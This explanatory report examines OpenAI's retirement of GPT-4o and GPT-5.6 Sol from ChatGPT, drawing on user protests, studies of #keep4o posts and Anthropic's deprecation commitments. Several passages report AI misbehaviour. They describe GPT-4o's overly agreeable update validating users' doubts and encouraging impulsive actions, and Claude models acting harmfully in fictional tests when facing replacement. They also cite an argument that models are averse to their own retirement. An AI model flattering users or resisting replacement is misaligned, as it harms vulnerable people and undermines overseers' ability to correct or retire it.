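They also assume that the judgments are independent, but 20 judgments from one person are not. Someone who likes long sentences will tend to choose the same model each time. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of judgments per person and r measures how alike one person's judgments are. With 20 judgments each and an r of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the study would need about 2,260 judgments from 113 people instead of 780 from 39.

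#### Whose preference to measure

An average can hide a minority's strong preference. If a tenth of subscribers preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's answer 90% of the time, and everyone else preferred GPT-6.2 Sol's 55% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol would win 49.5% of all comparisons. That looks like a tie, even though a tenth of subscribers would be losing a model they clearly prefer.

The researchers should therefore recruit both people who still choose GPT-5.6 and people who have moved on, and report their results separately. A strong preference for GPT-5.6's answers in the first group would support the complaints on X and Reddit, even if most subscribers were content with the new model. If that group chose GPT-5.6's answers no more often than chance, the complaints would more likely stem from familiarity with the old model than from the quality of its writing.

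## Earlier retirements and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within a week, and removed it permanently in February 2026. It has given GPT-5.6 users more notice than it gave GPT-4o users either time. Most of the complaints journalists have quoted about GPT-5.6's retirement concern work, whereas companionship was a large part of the GPT-4o protest.

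### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without advance notice. Each account lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5, and existing chats opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

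Willison (2025) explained in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing menu of models. Many users had stayed on the default model and never tried the newer ones, so GPT-5 would choose a suitable model for each request. This also took the choice away from people who had picked GPT-4o on purpose.

Altman relented the next day, writing that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o while OpenAI watched how much they used it. On 12 August the model returned to the menu on every paid plan, but not for free users. VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work.

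Some of the first complaints may have had a technical cause. In an update that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said the system that switched between models had failed for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". That failure can't explain why the protest continued for months.

### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a basic style, such as Friendly, and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o now because these improvements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

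Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice". Developers had longer, because OpenAI told API customers in November 2025 that it would withdraw `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the chat version of GPT-4o, in mid-February. VentureBeat described this as a transition of roughly three months. At that point OpenAI had not announced a date for removing the model from ChatGPT.

Subscribers who moved to the API on 13 February could use the chat version of GPT-4o for about four days before the API withdrawal left them with an older version. Wu notes that OpenAI never offered developers a permanent copy of the later GPT-4o, and that the newest fixed version dates from November 2024. GPT-5.6 subscribers will have a similar problem in December, because OpenAI never put the conversational Sol in the API.

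Wu found that protest posts under the hashtag #keep4o peaked around the February retirement rather than in August. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine’s Day* reported that some people who treated GPT-4o as a romantic partner were upset that the retirement fell on the day before Valentine's Day.

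#### Safety concerns about GPT-4o

OpenAI had reasons to retire GPT-4o that it did not give in its notice. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable. OpenAI wrote that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. By the time of the retirement, the company also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that named GPT-4o.

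The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. That count doesn't establish that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models. GPT-4o was the default in the most popular chatbot for more than a year, so it would probably account for most cases even if every model carried the same risk.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon went further and treated the protest as evidence against the model. According to VentureBeat's summary, Roon argued that training had made GPT-4o so good at pleasing people that they campaigned to keep it. This could be true of some users, but people also campaign to keep products because they are useful. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what users did with the model and whether it helped them, which the number of protesters doesn't show.

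#### How many people 0.1% could be

A small share of ChatGPT's users can still be a large number of people. ContentGrip's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o amid backlash over AI emotional dependency* estimated that 800,000 people still used GPT-4o, assuming that OpenAI meant 0.1% of about 800 million users. OpenAI did not say which users it had counted. If it meant daily users, and there were 400 million, the number would be 400,000.

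The share also depends on who could choose the model. After August 2025, GPT-4o was an option on paid plans, but the 0.1% is probably a share of all users, including free ones. If 5% of users paid, the people who chose GPT-4o would make up 2% of those who had the option, 20 times the published share.

A daily figure also undercounts occasional users. If everyone who liked GPT-4o used it one day a week, its weekly users would be seven times its average daily users.

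Most people never change the default, whatever they think of the alternatives. In an August 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman said that only 7% of Plus subscribers had used a reasoning model on a typical day before GPT-5, although they were paying for access to several. The 0.1% figure strongly suggests that GPT-4o had become a minor part of ChatGPT's traffic, but it is weak evidence of how much the remaining users would lose.

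### Research on the protest

Two studies of #keep4o posts show more clearly what people thought they were losing. The first, Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), covers 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. They agreed closely, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

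Lai separates two kinds of loss. In about 13% of the posts, people described GPT-4o as a tool their work depended on. One person who ran a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. These users had learned the model's quirks and built prompts and routines around them, and much of that effort was wasted when the model changed.

In about 27% of posts, people described losing a companion. Some had given their GPT-4o a name and believed it could not exist on another model. Others said it had comforted them through anxiety or depression. These users were not comparing the two models' abilities, so a better test score for the new model would not have answered their complaint.

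The two groups overlap. Lai found both kinds of loss in 93 posts, almost half of those about dependence on a tool. A novelist who writes with a chatbot every day may value both its help and its company, and might not be able to say which matters more.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, interprets the protest as grief over an attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Lai's findings only partly support this. Attachment was the more common theme, but a person whose work routine no longer works has lost something practical and can often demonstrate it.

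Lai also tested whether people who felt that OpenAI had taken away their choice were more likely to demand rights, such as a say in which model they used. Such demands appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the share was 51.6%. Expressions of grief did not follow this pattern. The result suggests that how OpenAI removed the model angered people separately from the loss itself. It can't establish cause, though, and complaining that a change was forced is already similar to demanding rights.

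Wu's study is much larger. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, published between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts with interpretable text gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
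| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last row includes help with work and study, and 63% of those posts also mentioned trust or a relationship. This is more evidence that people often saw the model as both a tool and a companion.

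Wu's percentages are less certain than Lai's because a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts. Wu has checked the sorting of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, using five AI models and one human researcher. They agreed moderately well on the main categories. Wu has not yet run the same checks on themes or demands.

Posts from a campaign can't show how ordinary ChatGPT users felt, and neither can the complaints about GPT-5.6. Accounts in Lai's sample averaged about four posts each, and those in Wu's averaged about ten. If 800,000 people still used GPT-4o, Wu's 6,270 accounts would equal less than 1% of that number.

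Research on companion apps suggests that the grief was not unique to GPT-4o. Lai summarises Jaime Banks's 2024 study of the closure of Soulmate, an AI companion app. Some users described the closure as a deletion and others as a departure or a death. Those who thought their companion's personality could be moved tried to recreate it on another service, while those who believed it existed only in Soulmate mourned it. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users also spoke of a death, although the app kept running.

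Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune (2026) that healthy users might be fine after losing a favourite chatbot, but that very attached users could grieve. Johnson also thought that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising conversation with a friendly chatbot. A company can't tell from usage figures alone which users belong to which group.

### How the GPT-5.6 complaints compare

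Most of the published complaints about GPT-5.6 are about losing a tool for writing or security research. People made similar complaints in August 2025, when they told OpenAI that GPT-5 was less creative than GPT-4o. Such complaints are easier to settle than grief over losing a model, because users can test them.

Some people do describe GPT-5.6 as a companion. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声* reports that one user felt as if they were losing a friend and another called the model a creative partner in Codex. Reddit users said that moving documents and settings to a new model could not reproduce the rhythm of their old conversations. No one has systematically counted these posts, so companionship may be a smaller theme this time, or journalists may have quoted fewer such comments.

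Users may be less attached to GPT-5.6 Sol than they were to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 641 days, mostly as the default, and was available to free users. The conversational version of GPT-5.6 Sol will have been available for 139 days, only on paid plans. Wu argues that a model's value to a person builds up through long use. But Lai notes earlier research in which people formed deep attachments quickly, so a short time in ChatGPT doesn't rule them out.

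The circumstances differ more clearly than the complaints do:

| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in ChatGPT | None | 15 days | 30 days |
| Time to try a newer model first | None | About two months with GPT-5.2 | 77 days with GPT-6, up to 30 with GPT-6.2 |
| Chat version in the API | Yes | Ended about four days later | Never offered |
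| Share of users | Not given | 0.1% a day | Not given |
| OpenAI's response to protest | Restored it for paying users | Went ahead | No change announced |

OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 is a poor guide to what it will do now. It had given no notice then, and Altman admitted the mistake. In February, OpenAI gave some notice and had established replacements, and it kept to its decision despite a larger protest. The GPT-5.6 retirement is more like the one in February. But the GPT-4o protest peaked around the time the model was removed, so the reaction to GPT-5.6 may not have peaked yet.

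GPT-4.5 is another precedent, though the evidence is thin. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before removing it in June 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI tourne discrètement la page GPT-4 dans ChatGPT* reported that several users on X were annoyed and quoted one who said GPT-4.5 was still the best model for writing. Less than six months later, another user gave GPT-5.6 much the same praise. GPT-5.6 had not come out when OpenAI announced GPT-4.5's retirement, so some writers evidently come to like newer models, but the two users may have different tastes.

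### Alternatives to removal on a fixed date

A company could give longer notice, charge for access to old models, keep them in the API or release their weights. The cost of the first two depends largely on how much hardware the old model uses. In the invented example earlier, retiring a model that received 3% of requests freed 40 processors. If each processor costs $2 an hour, keeping the old model costs about $58,400 a month.

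#### Longer notice

Two more months would add a one-time cost of about $117,000 in this example. Professionals could finish projects on the old model and test a replacement properly. Platformer argued in 2025 that people deserve at least several months. OpenAI already gives developers that long for most API models, so it is feasible, although it would delay freeing capacity for newer models.

Advance notice only delays the loss for someone attached to a companion, but it still has some value because it gives them a chance to say goodbye. One person in Lai's sample regretted not having had that chance.

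#### A paid legacy option

Reddit users have proposed a separate menu for old models, with usage limits or an extra fee if necessary, according to ASCII.jp. The example's $58,400 a month would come to $5.84 each for 10,000 subscribers but $58.40 each for 1,000. The price would tend to rise as people left, which could lead more to leave. Slower answers or service from a single region would reduce the cost.

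A fee would also provide better evidence of demand than posts on X, since people would have to decide what the model was worth to them. The main objection is that charging isolated people to keep a chatbot companion they feel unable to leave gives a company a financial interest in their dependence. The company would also have to maintain the safeguards of a model it no longer improves.

#### Continued API access

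OpenAI has chosen this option for GPT-5.6. Developers keep a stable model and pay for what they use, but OpenAI frees up less hardware. Ordinary subscribers benefit only if someone builds a convenient app around the API. In 2025, Willison thought some ChatGPT users might move to such apps to keep using GPT-4o.

An old model can also cost more than a newer one. By November 2025, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.1. API access to old models ends too, as it will for GPT-4o in January.

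#### Releasing the weights

If OpenAI published a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware could run it indefinitely, and researchers could keep studying it. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) recommends openly available models because a provider can't retire a model that users run on their own servers. Few subscribers own the processors that a large model needs, but hosting companies could run the model for them.

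In Wu's study, only 3.5% of the posts that made a specific demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes open weights. The low share may be due as much to how technical the idea is as to a lack of interest.

Releasing a model's weights spares OpenAI the cost of hosting it, but the company can't then recall the model or correct its faults, and competitors can study it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the greater problem is security, because people who hold the weights can train away its refusals to help with hacking. Release is therefore much riskier for Sol than for GPT-4o, whose best-known danger was its effect on vulnerable users.

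### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic also retires old Claude models, which has distressed some users. About 200 people attended a mock funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco in August 2025, according to Platformer. Three months later, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) set out a different approach.

Anthropic's main promise was to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap because it doesn't require keeping processors available for requests. Anthropic could therefore bring any of these models back, but the promise gives users no right to use them in the meantime, and Anthropic does not publish the weights.

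Anthropic gave the same basic reason as OpenAI for not keeping every model available, saying that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. This supports OpenAI's general argument about capacity, but Anthropic has the same commercial interest in making that argument, and neither company published figures.

The company also promised to interview each model about its retirement and record any preferences, without committing to act on them. It was concerned partly about safety, because some Claude models had behaved harmfully in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have experiences that matter morally.

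Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that ending their service disrespects them. The argument relies heavily on the models' statements about themselves. Anthropic cautions that such statements can depend on the context of the interview, so they are uncertain evidence of a lasting preference.

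Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it would keep the model available to all paying subscribers of its Claude app and to developers on request. This is close to the legacy menu that GPT-5.6 users have proposed, without an extra fee. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it, and made no commitment to do the same for other models.

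Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations*. On 23 November, the day OpenAI announced the end of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, Anthropic told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. That is twice the notice GPT-5.6 subscribers received but much less than the six months OpenAI normally gives its API customers.

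Anthropic also publishes the earliest date each active model might retire from its developer platforms, though it calls these dates tentative and they don't cover the Claude app. The date for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is 9 November 2027. Developers can therefore plan for about a year of use from a model's release, which ChatGPT users can't do under OpenAI's two-generations rule.

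Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* suggests that people who miss a particular model's character try newer models as soon as the company announces a retirement. Users can also turn on memory, or ask Claude to review conversations they enjoyed and write instructions for a similar style. Anthropic acknowledges that these methods can't fully recreate the experience of a particular model. ChatGPT users could try the same methods with GPT-6.2.
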